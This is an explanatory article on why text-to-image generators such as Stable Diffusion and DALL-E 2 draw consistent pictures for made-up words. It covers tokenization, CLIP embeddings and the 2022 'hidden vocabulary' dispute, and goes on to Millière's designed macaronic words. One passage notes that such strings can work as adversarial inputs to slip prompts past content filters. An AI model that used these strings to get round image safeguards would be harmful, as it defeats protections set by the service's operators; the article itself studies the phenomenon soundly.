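# Made-up words and gibberish that text-to-image models read as concepts

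## How does an image generator read a word it has never seen?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The prompt can include made-up words, which have no dictionary meaning in any language, and some of these words repeatedly produce the same kind of picture. In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) gave the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "a crashax" sixteen times, with a different random start each time. The pictures consistently showed dune buggies and similar off-road vehicles. Fraser looked for a product, place or creature called "crashax" and found none.

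Such words became widely known in 2022, when two researchers reported that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had a "hidden vocabulary". The way a generator processes a prompt explains why a meaningless string produces a picture, but not why it produces a particular one. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are often fragments of words. A text encoder then turns the tokens into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images. Texts and images with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The embeddings guide a process that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains.

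### Cutting the prompt into tokens

No model can keep an entry for every word someone might type. Translation programs of the mid-2010s typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words, and they had to copy any other word or look it up in a dictionary. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) avoided this limit by filling the vocabulary with fragments of words. They found the fragments by adapting byte pair encoding, a data-compression method from 1994.

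Byte-pair encoding starts from single characters plus a marker for the end of a word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. The designer chooses the number of merges. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several.

Sennrich and colleagues illustrated this with a training list of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The table shows their four merges and the result of applying each one to "lower", which is not on the list. A dot marks the end of a word.

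| Merge | Pair joined | Words containing the pair | "lower" after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r + · | newer, wider | l o w e r· |
| 2 | l + o | low, lowest | lo w e r· |
| 3 | lo + w | low, lowest | low e r· |
| 4 | e + r· | newer, wider | low er· |

Several pairs tie at two occurrences each, so the order of the merges is partly arbitrary. The four merges split the unseen word into "low" and "er", as a grammarian would. But they also split the nonsense string "wilower" into "w", "i", "low" and "er". The procedure doesn't distinguish rare words from made-up ones or check that the pieces belong together.

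Many image generators take their tokens from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Its vocabulary holds 49,152 tokens, all in lower case. CLIP's tokenizer code, *simple tokenizer*, works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it can encode even unfamiliar symbols. This method is meant to avoid the label "UNK", for unknown, that older systems gave to words outside their vocabulary. The tokenizer can therefore encode "Crashax", probably as "crash" and "ax". It may not split a word where an English speaker would, because it merges bytes into tokens based only on what was frequent in the training text.

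### From tokens to embeddings

A token starts out as a number in a list, and CLIP's training ties it to pictures. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes that training. OpenAI collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. To cover many subjects, it searched for texts containing any of 500,000 terms, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. A made-up word would not be on such a list, but its fragments occur in the captions of many pictures.

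CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings in one shared space. OpenAI trained them on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Each batch has about 1.07 billion possible pairings of an image with a text, of which only 32,768 are genuine. Training adjusted both encoders so that genuine pairs moved closer together in the shared space and the others moved apart. OpenAI gave the encoders no definitions, so they learned only from which text came with which image.

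"Closer" here has an exact meaning, cosine similarity. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where the top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The value runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). Real embeddings in the version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion uses have 768 numbers, but two are enough to see how it works. Suppose the text "a bird" sits at (3, 4) and a photograph of a sparrow at (4, 3). Both have length 5, so the similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A photograph of a bicycle at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 against "a bird".

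Suppose the encoder places a made-up word at (5, 12), which has length 13. The word scores 56 / 65 = 0.86 against the sparrow and −16 / 65 = −0.25 against the bicycle. By this measure it is a good match for a bird, though no one intended it to be. The encoder gives every string a position in the space, and any position is nearer to some pictures than to others.

CLIP's text encoder gives a string of several tokens a single position, called its embedding. It puts a start marker before the prompt and an end-of-text token after it, then passes everything through a stack of layers in which each token's numbers take in information from the tokens before it, but not from those after it. The end-of-text token comes last, so it alone can draw on the whole prompt, and CLIP uses its final numbers as the embedding. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) traced how information flows through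 Stable Diffusion's encoder and found that the end-of-text token drew on the other tokens more than any other token did, in every prompt they tested. This is expected, given the one-way design. They also found that its attention shifted slightly toward meaningful words, such as "umbrella", in the deeper layers.

A made-up word typed on its own is also an odd input because the texts in CLIP's training data were rarely single words. OpenAI found that CLIP classified a standard set of photographs 1.3% more accurately when each label was placed in the phrase "A photo of a ...". The surrounding words therefore help determine how CLIP interprets a prompt, even when the label is an ordinary word.

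### From embeddings to a picture

Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which generates images in a compressed form. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, takes 786,432 numbers, and one network compresses these to 16,384. The developers added random noise to compressed pictures and trained a second network to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, for perhaps fifty steps. A decoder then expands the result into pixels.

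The seed is a number that determines the noise the generator starts from. The generator produces the same picture whenever the prompt, seed and settings are the same. Using a different seed changes the layout and details, and sometimes the subject.

The image generator uses the text at every step through cross-attention, which compares each region of the unfinished picture with each token's embedding and gives more weight to the tokens that match best. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the network receives the encoder's full output instead of a single summary. That output has 77 rows, one for each token position, with 768 numbers in each. A fragment like "crash" can therefore affect the picture directly, as well as through the end-of-text token.

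One more device matters for nonsense. At each step the program makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt ($c$) and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t)+\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t)\bigr]$$

Here $z_t$ is the unfinished picture, $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\eta$ is the guidance strength, typically 7.5. If the network predicts 0.20 for some value without the prompt and 0.24 with it, the program uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. A prompt that changes the prediction only slightly can still change the picture a lot. The arithmetic is the same for gibberish as for a sentence.

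The formula also shows that the program can draw with no text at all. CompVis trained two of the Stable Diffusion versions on the model card to do this by leaving out the text in 10% of the training. In *The Market in the Model*, Salvaggio (2026) makes pictures from the prompt "commodity" at several guidance strengths, using the same seed each time. At 0 the program still produces a picture, though the prompt has no influence on it. At 3 the picture has vague shelves and packaging, at 12 it has shelves of packaged goods in strong colours, and at 25 it breaks up into neon circles.

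DALL-E 2 takes a detour. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, split the job between two components, which they called the prior and the decoder. The prior takes the caption and its CLIP text embedding and predicts an image embedding, that is, the numbers CLIP might assign to a picture that suits the caption. The decoder paints a small picture from that embedding, 64 by 64 pixels, and two further networks enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side. With $y$ for the caption, $z$ for the image embedding and $x$ for the picture, the chance of getting a given picture is

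$$P(x\mid y)=P(x\mid z,y)\,P(z\mid y)$$

where the last factor belongs to the prior and the other to the decoder. Chance enters at both stages. The version of the prior that worked best starts from noise itself, produces two candidate embeddings and keeps the one that better matches the text.

For a made-up word, this means that DALL-E 2 converts the string into the embedding of some plausible picture before it paints anything. Stable Diffusion has no such stage; its text embeddings act on the noise directly. (The choice of text encoder varies as well. Google's Imagen uses a large language model called T5-XXL, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) relates, and the generator Flux.1 combines T5-XXL with CLIP.)

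Tokens also affect how well a model draws written words. Ramesh and colleagues noted that DALL-E 2 struggled to write coherent text in its pictures, such as a sign meant to say "deep learning". They suspected that CLIP embeddings do not record spelling precisely and that byte pair encoding made the problem worse. A model that receives "deep" as one token isn't given its four letters, so it has to learn what the written word looks like from training images that show it.

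### Why one picture proves little

A generator built this way cannot reject a word. The tokenizer splits any string into pieces, the encoder gives it a position, and the noise removal always ends in a picture. That picture will usually be detailed and well composed because the network learned from pictures like that, so its quality is not evidence that the word affected what it shows.

In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) examined what the commercial generator Midjourney draws when a prompt gives it little information. They wrote 130 prompts, including invented names, garbled words, web addresses and words from Finnish and Tagalog, and made four pictures from each with a single fixed seed setting. Ten motifs recurred across unrelated prompts, including a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Someone who got that picture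 after trying only one of the prompts might well have concluded that the string meant "bird".

Real words can also produce these default images, as "kinkku", the Finnish word for ham, did. The result depends on how strongly the training data linked a string to pictures, and that link may be weak even for a real word.

The default image depends heavily on the seed. When Simonen and colleagues kept the prompt and changed the seed, they got different default images that shared some motifs, though a viewer might not have connected them. They also searched 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made from short prompts, mostly with random seeds. They found 36,243 recurring pictures, but none of the ten motifs from the fixed-seed experiment. So some of the similarity between images in that experiment probably came from the starting noise.

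People can supply the missing meaning themselves. In the same study, 48 participants rated how satisfied they were with pictures, given the prompts they were shown. One prompt described a woman with a black raven on her head, but the researchers had made the picture with the string "Greagoft" in place of "raven". Its average rating was 4.9 out of 7, slightly above the 4.6 for a picture made from the exact prompt shown. But when a nonsense string replaced "leaves and flowers" in another prompt, the rating was only 2.6.

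Drawing a made-up word from many seeds shows whether its subject stays the same when the noise changes. DALL-E 2's decoder shows why this helps. When Ramesh and colleagues generated several pictures from one image embedding, with fresh noise each time, the essential content stayed (a clock in a painting, for instance) and minor details changed. Content that stays the same when the noise changes must come from something else. That could be the model's general tendencies rather than the word, so the test also requires drawing other strings from the same seeds. A subject that appears for all of them isn't evidence about the word. Fraser ran both checks, using the same sixteen seeds for "crashax" and for 353 other strings. Each crashax picture matched another crashax picture more closely than it matched any picture from the other strings.

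## What did the DALL-E 2 experiments show, and did they hold up?

DALL-E 2 often painted gibberish when a prompt asked for a picture with writing in it. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis of the University of Texas at Austin reported that this gibberish was less random than it looked. When they typed some of it back in as a prompt, they got pictures of particular things, such as birds and vegetables.

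Daras announced on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had "a secret language", and news sites carried the story within days. He and Dimakis made two separate claims. The first was that certain made-up words reliably produce certain pictures. The second was that DALL-E 2 paints such words into its own pictures with meanings that match the prompt, so that a prompt about vegetables produces lettering that means "vegetables". The evidence for the first claim is good for one string and weak for the rest, and the evidence for the second is weak throughout.

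### From a picture back to a prompt

The method needs only the ordinary prompt box. Daras and Dimakis started with prompts that call for writing, such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles". DALL-E 2 drew the farmers and added text that looked like gibberish. They transcribed the text and submitted pieces of it as new prompts, with no English around them.

The farmers picture contained two strings, "Vicootes", which produced images of dishes with vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which produced images of birds. Daras took the farmers to be talking about birds getting at their vegetables. A prompt for two whales talking about food, again with subtitles, led to the string "Wa ch zod rea", which produced images of seafood.

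Many of the letters in the images were distorted, and the researchers had to judge by eye what they were, according to the newsletter article *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary*. Accounts of the text in the whales picture differ. Daras's own web page gives it as "Wa ch zod rea", but Sankaran (2022), in *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests*, gives it as "wa ch zod ahaakes rea" and says the researchers typed in the shorter version. If Sankaran is right, someone dropped a word between the picture and the prompt. Daras's page also spells the second word of the bird string in two ways, ending in "-tars" in one place and "-tais" in the others. This may only be a typing slip, but different letters can mean different tokens, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to know exactly what text the researchers entered.

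The researchers also acknowledged that it took "a lot of experimentation" to find gibberish that gave consistent pictures. The philosopher Raphaël Millière examined the method soon afterwards, looking for a more dependable way to build such words. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022), he judged that most of the text DALL-E 2 draws has no reliable link to any visual concept when typed back as a prompt. The famous strings were therefore selected through trial and error, and the original paper gives no count of the strings that failed.

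### Why DALL-E 2 paints gibberish

DALL-E 2's developers suspected that the model's bad lettering came from CLIP's embeddings and tokens. The prompts about farmers and whales make lettering even harder because they give a topic but not the wording. "A sign that says deep learning" contains the words that should appear on the sign, while "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" doesn't contain the subtitles. The generator has to produce something that looks like a line of text without a specific line to copy.

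The small size of the decoder's first picture probably also contributes to the garbled text. That picture is 64 pixels wide, so a twenty-character subtitle running its full width has about three pixels of width per character, too few for most letters to be recognisable. The enlarging networks must then produce letter strokes from blurred shapes. The developers blamed the small first picture for missing detail in crowded scenes, and it seems likely to affect lettering in the same way.

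The AI researcher Joscha Bach offered a similar explanation in *Thread by Joscha Bach* (2022), while the story was spreading. He wrote that DALL-E generates letters and parts of letters and tries to piece them together, which works better for scenes than for spelling. Misplacing a stroke often produces a different letter, while a tree with a misplaced branch is still a tree.

Bad spelling can still carry information. A child who misspells "vegetables" will probably still write a V near the beginning. So the text DALL-E 2 draws could be gibberish to a reader and still have some connection with the caption. Whether it does is an empirical question, separate from what the strings do when used as prompts.

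### What the strings produced

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the London non-profit 80,000 Hours, tried several of the prompts and published his results on Twitter, concluding that DALL-E had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one yet. Most press accounts reported his results alongside those of Daras and Dimakis. The table shows what both sides reported for each string when it was the whole prompt.

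| Prompt | Subject of the pictures | How often |
|---|---|---|
| "Apoploe vesrreaitais" | birds, sometimes flying insects | most attempts, according to Daras and Dimakis; every time, according to Hilton |
| "Vicootes" | dishes with vegetables | no figure |
| "Wa ch zod rea" | seafood | no figure |
| "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" | bugs and pests | about half the pictures; the others showed mostly other animals |
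| "tiboer" | sports | about four pictures in ten |
| gibberish drawn for "An image of the word airplane" | airplanes | "frequently" |

These results vary widely in strength and depend on how broadly one defines the subject. The long phrase that supposedly means "bugs" gave bugs in about half the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. A translation of "animals" would have succeeded nearly every time, while "beetles" would presumably have failed most of the time. The researchers chose the translation after looking at the pictures, so any success rate is hard to interpret. Daras did something similar when he described the bird string as meaning "something that flies", which also includes insects.

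*DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* attributes to the researchers the bolder idea that pictures people see as unrelated might share a feature the model has picked up. This is possible, since a network need not group pictures as people do. But unless someone can specify the shared feature in advance, no set of pictures could count against the idea.

If DALL-E 2 has a vocabulary, these strings should behave somewhat like words. The word "bird" produces birds whatever the seed, still produces them after "a cartoon of", and can be combined with other words in a sentence. Made-up words can be tested for the same three properties. The claim about drawn text requires a fourth test, of whether the lettering in a picture has a real connection with the caption that produced it.

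### Consistency from one seed to the next

DALL-E 2 consistently draws birds when given "Apoploe vesrreaitais", even though each image starts from new random noise. The best evidence comes from a critic, Hilton, who was looking for failures but still wrote that the string gives birds every time, "so there's for sure something to this".

"Every time" would be more informative with a number attached. A string that really produced its subject in half of all pictures would do so ten times in a row with a probability of

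$$0.5^{10}\approx 0.001$$

or about once in a thousand attempts. Ten birds in ten pictures would therefore separate the bird string clearly from the bug phrase. They would not establish that the string never fails. A string with a true success rate of 75% would get ten out of ten about once in eighteen attempts, which is not very rare.

The evidence for the weaker strings is much less certain. In reply to Hilton's criticism, Daras offered "tiboer", which came from a prompt about two men talking about soccer, and said it seemed to produce sports in about four images out of ten. If that means four images in a single batch of ten, the standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to about 74%.

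DALL-E 2 might also have default images, like those Simonen and colleagues found in Midjourney. If it tended to draw birds for odd-looking prompts, the bird string would look meaningful even if it had no special effect. The other strings are some evidence against this because they produced vegetables, seafood and sports. But they are a poor substitute for a proper comparison, since Daras and Dimakis picked them because each seemed to have its own subject.

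Hilton's overall verdict was harsher than his remark about birds. He wrote that the results were starting to look like "stochastic, random noise". Noise in this sense would make the subject change from run to run. Bach also called the strings random, but he meant that they are arbitrary and can still "point to consistent regions in the embedding space", just as a randomly chosen telephone number reaches the same household each time. The birds fit Bach's account better. So does a finding in The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* that removing single characters from the gibberish seemed to damage the pictures in very specific ways, which should not happen if the spelling had no influence.

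Hilton did suggest that the spelling of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" might matter because it could look like the scientific name of a bird or a bug. Millière pursued this idea, an explanation discussed later, by examining the phrase's tokens.

### What happens when the prompt gets longer

Hilton thought a secret language would need terms that apply across prompts, including more complex ones that ask for a different style. When he added "3d render" to the bug phrase, he got images that Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* describes as undersea creatures and rocks. When he added a request for cartoons instead, he got grandmothers.

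The sea creatures are arguably close to the expected result, since the phrase alone produced all kinds of animals, but the grandmothers are not. An English speaker who adds "cartoon" to "bugs" expects cartoon bugs, and DALL-E 2 could generally change a picture's style without losing its subject.

Daras and Dimakis had a counterexample, the bird string. "Painting of Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced a painting of a bird, and they reported that the string worked across diverse styles, although it sometimes produced flying insects instead of birds. Both sides' results can be correct, because they tested different strings. Stability across contexts then depends on the string. The bird string is fairly stable, but the bug phrase, which was only half reliable to begin with, mostly is not.

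Daras answered Hilton in a further thread, quoted in HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. He said the vocabulary seemed robust in "easy" prompts and sometimes in "neutral" ones, but not in "hard" ones. For instance, "Vicootes" meant vegetables in some contexts but not in others. He suggested that the tokens might leave the generator with low confidence, so that small changes to the prompt push it in random directions.

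Adding a phrase to a prompt changes the embedding that guides the picture. For an ordinary word such as "bug", the training captions would have included many combinations with style words, so the model could learn that a bug remains a bug in a cartoon or a 3D render. A made-up word has no such history, so its embedding might lie close to those of insect pictures when the word stands alone but far from them when "cartoon" is added. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it at the time because users could not inspect DALL-E 2's internal numbers.

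The reply is less satisfying as a defence of the original claim, though, because it needs a way to tell hard prompts from easy ones before seeing the picture. Otherwise any failure could be blamed on a hard prompt, and no result would count against the vocabulary. It is also odd to call a prompt hard because it includes "cartoon", since adding that word causes no trouble with real words.

Daras's second answer was that the strings are an adversarial attack, meaning an input chosen to make a model behave unexpectedly. An attack need not work every time, and he argued that unpredictable behaviour in even one case out of ten would be a serious security and interpretability problem. That seems right for security, and it is why the subject matters for prompt filters. Someone who wants to slip a prompt past a filter can try ten times and keep one picture. But the argument doesn't show that the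 strings work as words, because a string that produces vegetables one time in ten is hardly a word for vegetables.

Daras and Dimakis later added a limitations section to their paper and replaced "secret language" with "hidden vocabulary", though Daras's web page still refers to words "from the DALLE-2 language".

### Can the strings form a sentence?

The most striking demonstration combined two strings in one prompt. "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" produced pictures of birds eating bugs. This is what one would expect if the strings mean "birds" and "bugs", and it seems unlikely to happen by luck. Daras and Dimakis were cautious, writing in their abstract that the prompts are often consistent in isolation and "also sometimes in combinations".

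The demonstration is weaker than it looks, because birds commonly eat bugs. If only the bird string had any effect, the prompt would amount to "birds eating" followed by noise, and a generator trained on photographs of birds would naturally put an insect or a worm in the beak. Two simple comparisons could have settled whether the bug string had any effect. The researchers could have replaced it with other gibberish to see whether the bugs disappeared. They could also have swapped the two strings, which ought to produce bugs eating birds, a scene that few training pictures would suggest.

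Even ordinary words might fail that second comparison. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) studied how DALL-E 2 connects the words of a prompt to the things in the picture. People normally give each word in a sentence a single role, but DALL-E 2 did not always do so. When a noun had two senses, it sometimes drew both in the same picture. A word could also alter two separate objects, or appear as one object while changing the properties of another.

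A picture with a bird and a bug in it doesn't prove that the generator worked out who was eating whom, since it might just have drawn everything the prompt mentioned. A failed combination is also weak evidence that the strings lack meaning, because a generator that muddles real words would muddle made-up words too, even if they did have meanings. The Conversation counted such failures as a reason to doubt that DALL-E 2 had a language, noting that gibberish words don't necessarily combine into coherent pictures the way words in a real language would. A fair test would run "birds eating bugs" and the gibberish version equally often and see how much worse the gibberish does. Daras and Dimakis reported no such comparison.

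The experiments show no sign of grammar. English words such as "eating" and "painting of" supply all the structure in the prompts, and the made-up strings only fill the places where nouns would go. The results could therefore support, at most, the claim that DALL-E 2 has a vocabulary. The Conversation similarly concluded that DALL-E 2 probably had no secret language but might have its own vocabulary, though nobody could be sure even of that.

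### Does the drawn text match the caption?

The remaining test is whether the farmers and whales were really saying something, the idea that made the story so popular. The most reliable string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", fits this idea awkwardly because it produces birds but came from a prompt about vegetables. Daras suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that were after their crops. However, farmers might plausibly discuss rain, tractors, dogs, prices or the neighbours, and a similar explanation would have been available if the string had produced any of these.

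Bach accepted that the made-up words produced birds. He wrote that the effect was "not a hoax", but that the supposed connection with DALL-E's drawn text was spurious. His main evidence was that the model produces different "secret words" when given the same request again. If DALL-E 2 had a word for vegetables in anything like the usual sense, one would expect that word to appear repeatedly in pictures about vegetables. Bach gave no counts either, but this is easy to check with any prompt that asks for subtitles.

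His account of how the pictures arise is less reliable. He described DALL-E as starting from noise and adjusting the picture until no small change would increase its measured similarity to the text. Some earlier generators used CLIP in roughly this way, but DALL-E 2 uses its prior and decoder. This doesn't affect his conclusion, because in both designs an arbitrary string has a fixed position in the embedding space and can repeatedly lead to the same subject.

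Hilton tried to repeat the whales example. Felton (2022) reports in *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* that Hilton's first few pictures had no legible text, not even gibberish, and that he kept going until one had text that read "Evve waeles". Hilton thought this was either nonsense or a corruption of "whales", and concluded that Daras "got lucky" when the text from his own whales picture happened to produce pictures of food.

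Daras replied that he could find other cases like the whales, and offered the soccer example, "tiboer", which produced sports in about four images out of ten. One more case found by searching does little to answer Hilton, who put such finds down to luck. Even so, sports fits a prompt about soccer, and seafood nearly fits whales talking about food. A few such matches could mean that the link is real but weak, or that someone tried many strings and remembered the good ones.

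A weak link could be real without any secret language for at least two reasons, the simpler of which is bad spelling. Bach granted that the drawn strings are "somewhat similar to what the input asks for", and "waeles" is an obvious example. "Vicootes" and "vegetables" also share a first letter and an ending. If DALL-E 2 garbles a word from the caption, the result may keep fragments of that word, which could pull a picture prompted with the result towards the original subject. The airplane example looks especially open to this explanation because its prompt asks for the written word "airplane". An almost correct spelling might well lead back to airplanes.

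The other possibility involves how models like CLIP respond to writing inside pictures. Millière mentions a well-known case in which a vision-language model classifies an apple as an iPod after someone sticks a paper label reading "ipod" on it. Words in a picture can therefore shift its position in the embedding space. DALL-E 2 learned to generate pictures that match given image embeddings, and it could conceivably have learned to favour lettering that suits the embedding of a vegetable scene, even when that lettering spells nothing. This is speculation, and none of the experiments on DALL-E 2's strings bears on it directly, but it is a reason not to dismiss the idea of a link as absurd.

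A fairly simple experiment could have tested the link. A researcher would choose ten captions on different topics in advance, take the first legible text from each picture, and enter it as a new prompt, without discarding anything. A judge who didn't know which string came from which caption would then match the ten resulting sets of pictures to the ten captions. Someone matching them at random would get one right on average. If judges regularly got five or six right, the drawn text would have to contain some information about the caption. Keeping the judge blind matters most, because it rules out explanations made up afterwards, such as the one about birds and farmers.

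### Missing comparisons, and a model that is gone

The paper also gives no results for control strings, meaning gibberish of similar length and appearance that did not come from DALL-E 2's pictures. Such strings could have shown whether the text in the pictures is special, which is a question throughout the dispute. If control strings produce birds or bugs as consistently as the gibberish from the pictures, the text isn't special, and Bach is right that any string might do. If the gibberish from the pictures does better, Daras and Dimakis found something that the later explanations need to account for. The experiment required only more prompts, with no access to the model's internals.

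A string that looks random can be a poor control because it may be a real word. Fraser included random strings in later work on Stable Diffusion and found that two of them, "gopis" and "coxen", referred to obscure but real things.

Outsiders had little chance to fill the gap in 2022 because, as The Conversation pointed out, only a small number of researchers and creative practitioners had access to DALL-E 2. It also advised readers to be sceptical of the pictures circulating on Twitter, since people had picked them by hand from many others. The same caution applies to the critics. Hilton's pictures of grandmothers were also selected for posting, and he gave no more trial counts than Daras did.

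Daras and Dimakis again wrote that DALL-E 2 "seems to have a hidden vocabulary" when the paper later appeared as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Millière thought this description might mislead. He doubted that even the bird string was as strongly associated with birds as the English word "bird", and he considered the method too unreliable for finding a string for a chosen subject.

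Weaviate's *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, a short post from a software company, reports that the procedure works on DALL-E 3, DALL-E 2's successor. Its example is "cagama gur gerano", which supposedly means "a fantasy creature". The post gives no counts, and the description is easy to match because a fantasy creature can look like almost anything. An invented name might also produce one without having a settled meaning.

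Nobody can now repeat the original tests through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI announced in its *Deprecation Reminder* that it would shut down DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on May 12, 2026. In *DALL-E closed May 12th 2026*, a post on a forum for app builders, Gino reported that an older app using DALL-E had begun to return errors and suspected that the shutdown was the cause. Tests on the newer image models that OpenAI recommended as replacements can show whether the bird string still produces birds, but not how often it did so in DALL-E 2.

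## Can made-up words be designed to produce a chosen picture?

Daras and Dimakis could find out what a string produced only by giving it to DALL-E 2. Millière, then at Columbia University, instead started with a subject, such as birds, and built a word that would make DALL-E 2 draw it. His August 2022 paper describes two ways of doing this. Macaronic prompts join pieces of real words from several languages. Evocative prompts are invented words that only resemble a class of words, such as the Latin names of species.

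His examples are good evidence that people can design such words, and that macaronic prompts let them choose the subject fairly precisely. He gives no success rates, so it is much less clear how often a designed word works.

### A word for birds

"Macaronic" originally described verse that mixes languages. Millière's bird example starts from the word for "birds" in German (Vögel), Italian (uccelli), French (oiseaux) and Spanish (pájaros). He took a piece of each and joined the pieces into "uccoisegeljaros":

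- "ucc" from uccelli
- "oise" from oiseaux
- "gel" from Vögel
- "jaros" from pájaros

DALL-E 2 drew birds for this word. Nothing in it looks like the English "bird", so the model can't simply have treated it as a misspelled English word, as it may have done with some of the strings that Daras and Dimakis found.

The pieces are weak hints on their own. "Gel", for example, is also something people put in their hair. Using four languages may help because the pieces have birds in common and little else. Suppose each piece had an embedding with 1 unit in the direction of "bird" and 2 units in some other direction, different for each piece and unrelated to the rest. A single piece would then have a cosine similarity to "bird" of

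$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+2^2}}\approx 0.45$$

In the average of all four pieces, the bird part stays at 1 while each unrelated part shrinks to 0.5, which gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+4\times 0.5^2}}\approx 0.71$$

A real text encoder does something more complicated than averaging, so this only illustrates why several weak hints might work better than one. One or two pieces might instead produce most of the effect, and leaving out one piece at a time would show which.

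Discover Magazine's *Made-Up Words Trick AI Text-To-Image Generators* reports that DALL-E 2 drew realistic pictures of the intended subject for several more of these words. The table breaks down three of them.

| Made-up word | Subject | Words that supply the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| falaiscoglieklippantilado | cliff | falaise (French), scogliera (Italian), Klippe (German), acantilado (Spanish) |
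| farpapmaripterling | butterfly | farfalla (Italian), papillon (French), mariposa (Spanish), Schmetterling (German) |
| coniglapkaninc | rabbit | coniglio (Italian), lapin (French), Kaninchen (German) |

The construction can be loose. In the cliff word, French "falaise" and Italian "scogliera" share a single "s". Millière also used a second butterfly word, "maripofarterling", with fewer pieces in a different order. So there is more than one made-up word for butterflies, and anyone with a dictionary can make another.

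Millière found that made-up words worked even when the foreign words they were built from were cut without regard to CLIP's token boundaries. A designer could try to cut along those boundaries so that the text encoder receives tokens that appeared in its training captions, but can't fully control the result, because the tokenizer splits the finished string from scratch and may merge letters across a join.

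Millière's list also includes a feeling, exasperation. If the method works for a feeling, it isn't limited to objects with a fixed shape. This example is weaker evidence about foreign languages than the bird word, because French "exaspération", Italian "esasperazione" and Spanish "exasperación" all look like the English word, so pieces of them could work as misspelled English. The German word on his list, "Enttäuschung", means "disappointment". That mistake would be hard to spot in the results, since disappointed and exasperated faces can look much the same.

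### Where the foreign words come from

According to Millière, as reported in Discover Magazine, DALL-E 2 recognizes the pieces because some of its training pictures must have had captions in other languages. This is very likely right, even for models trained mainly for English. OpenAI gathered CLIP's training pictures with search terms based on the English Wikipedia, but a search for "Paris" or "pizza" would presumably return some captions in French or Italian.

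In *Babel-ImageNet*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2023) measured how well CLIP models handle languages other than English. They collected translations of the labels in ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and dropped any translation spelled the same as the English label. They then had each model pick the label that best matched a photograph. One version of OpenAI's CLIP picked the right label 63% of the time in English, 21% in French, 17% in Spanish, 16% in German and Italian, 4% in Finnish, 2% in Chinese, and less than 1% in Russian or Arabic. Random guessing among the 799 French labels would be right about 0.13% of the time.

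Millière took his pieces from French, Spanish, German and Italian. These are this model's four best foreign languages among the sixteen for which Geigle and colleagues had the most labels, so his results come from favourable conditions. The only other language he tried was English, and a word built from Finnish, Polish and Turkish might do much worse.

Direct tests of DALL-E 2 are more encouraging. In *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, Saxon and Wang (2023) tested nine generators on 193 simple nouns in seven languages. They put each noun in a phrase like "a photograph of" and made ten pictures for it. They measured the average cosine similarity between the pictures for a foreign word and those for its English equivalent. The table shows the scores, multiplied by 100, for two of the generators. The English column compares the English pictures with one another, so its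 scores are roughly the highest a foreign word could get.

| Generator | English | Spanish | German | Chinese | Indonesian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 61 | 55 | 54 | 44 | 42 | 36 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 69 | 46 | 40 | 26 | 34 | 24 |

DALL-E 2's pictures for Spanish and German nouns resembled its pictures for English nouns almost as closely as the English pictures resembled each other. Even unrelated photographs have some similarity, so the score of 36 for Hebrew is not the percentage of Hebrew that the model knows. For the Hebrew word for "eye", the model consistently drew desert or Mediterranean scenery.

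Both the alphabet and the number of captions seem to matter. Saxon and Wang found that if a generator could draw a noun in Spanish, it could usually draw it in German and Indonesian too, but the link between Spanish and Japanese was weaker. This would help macaronic prompts, since languages that share an alphabet can share tokens.

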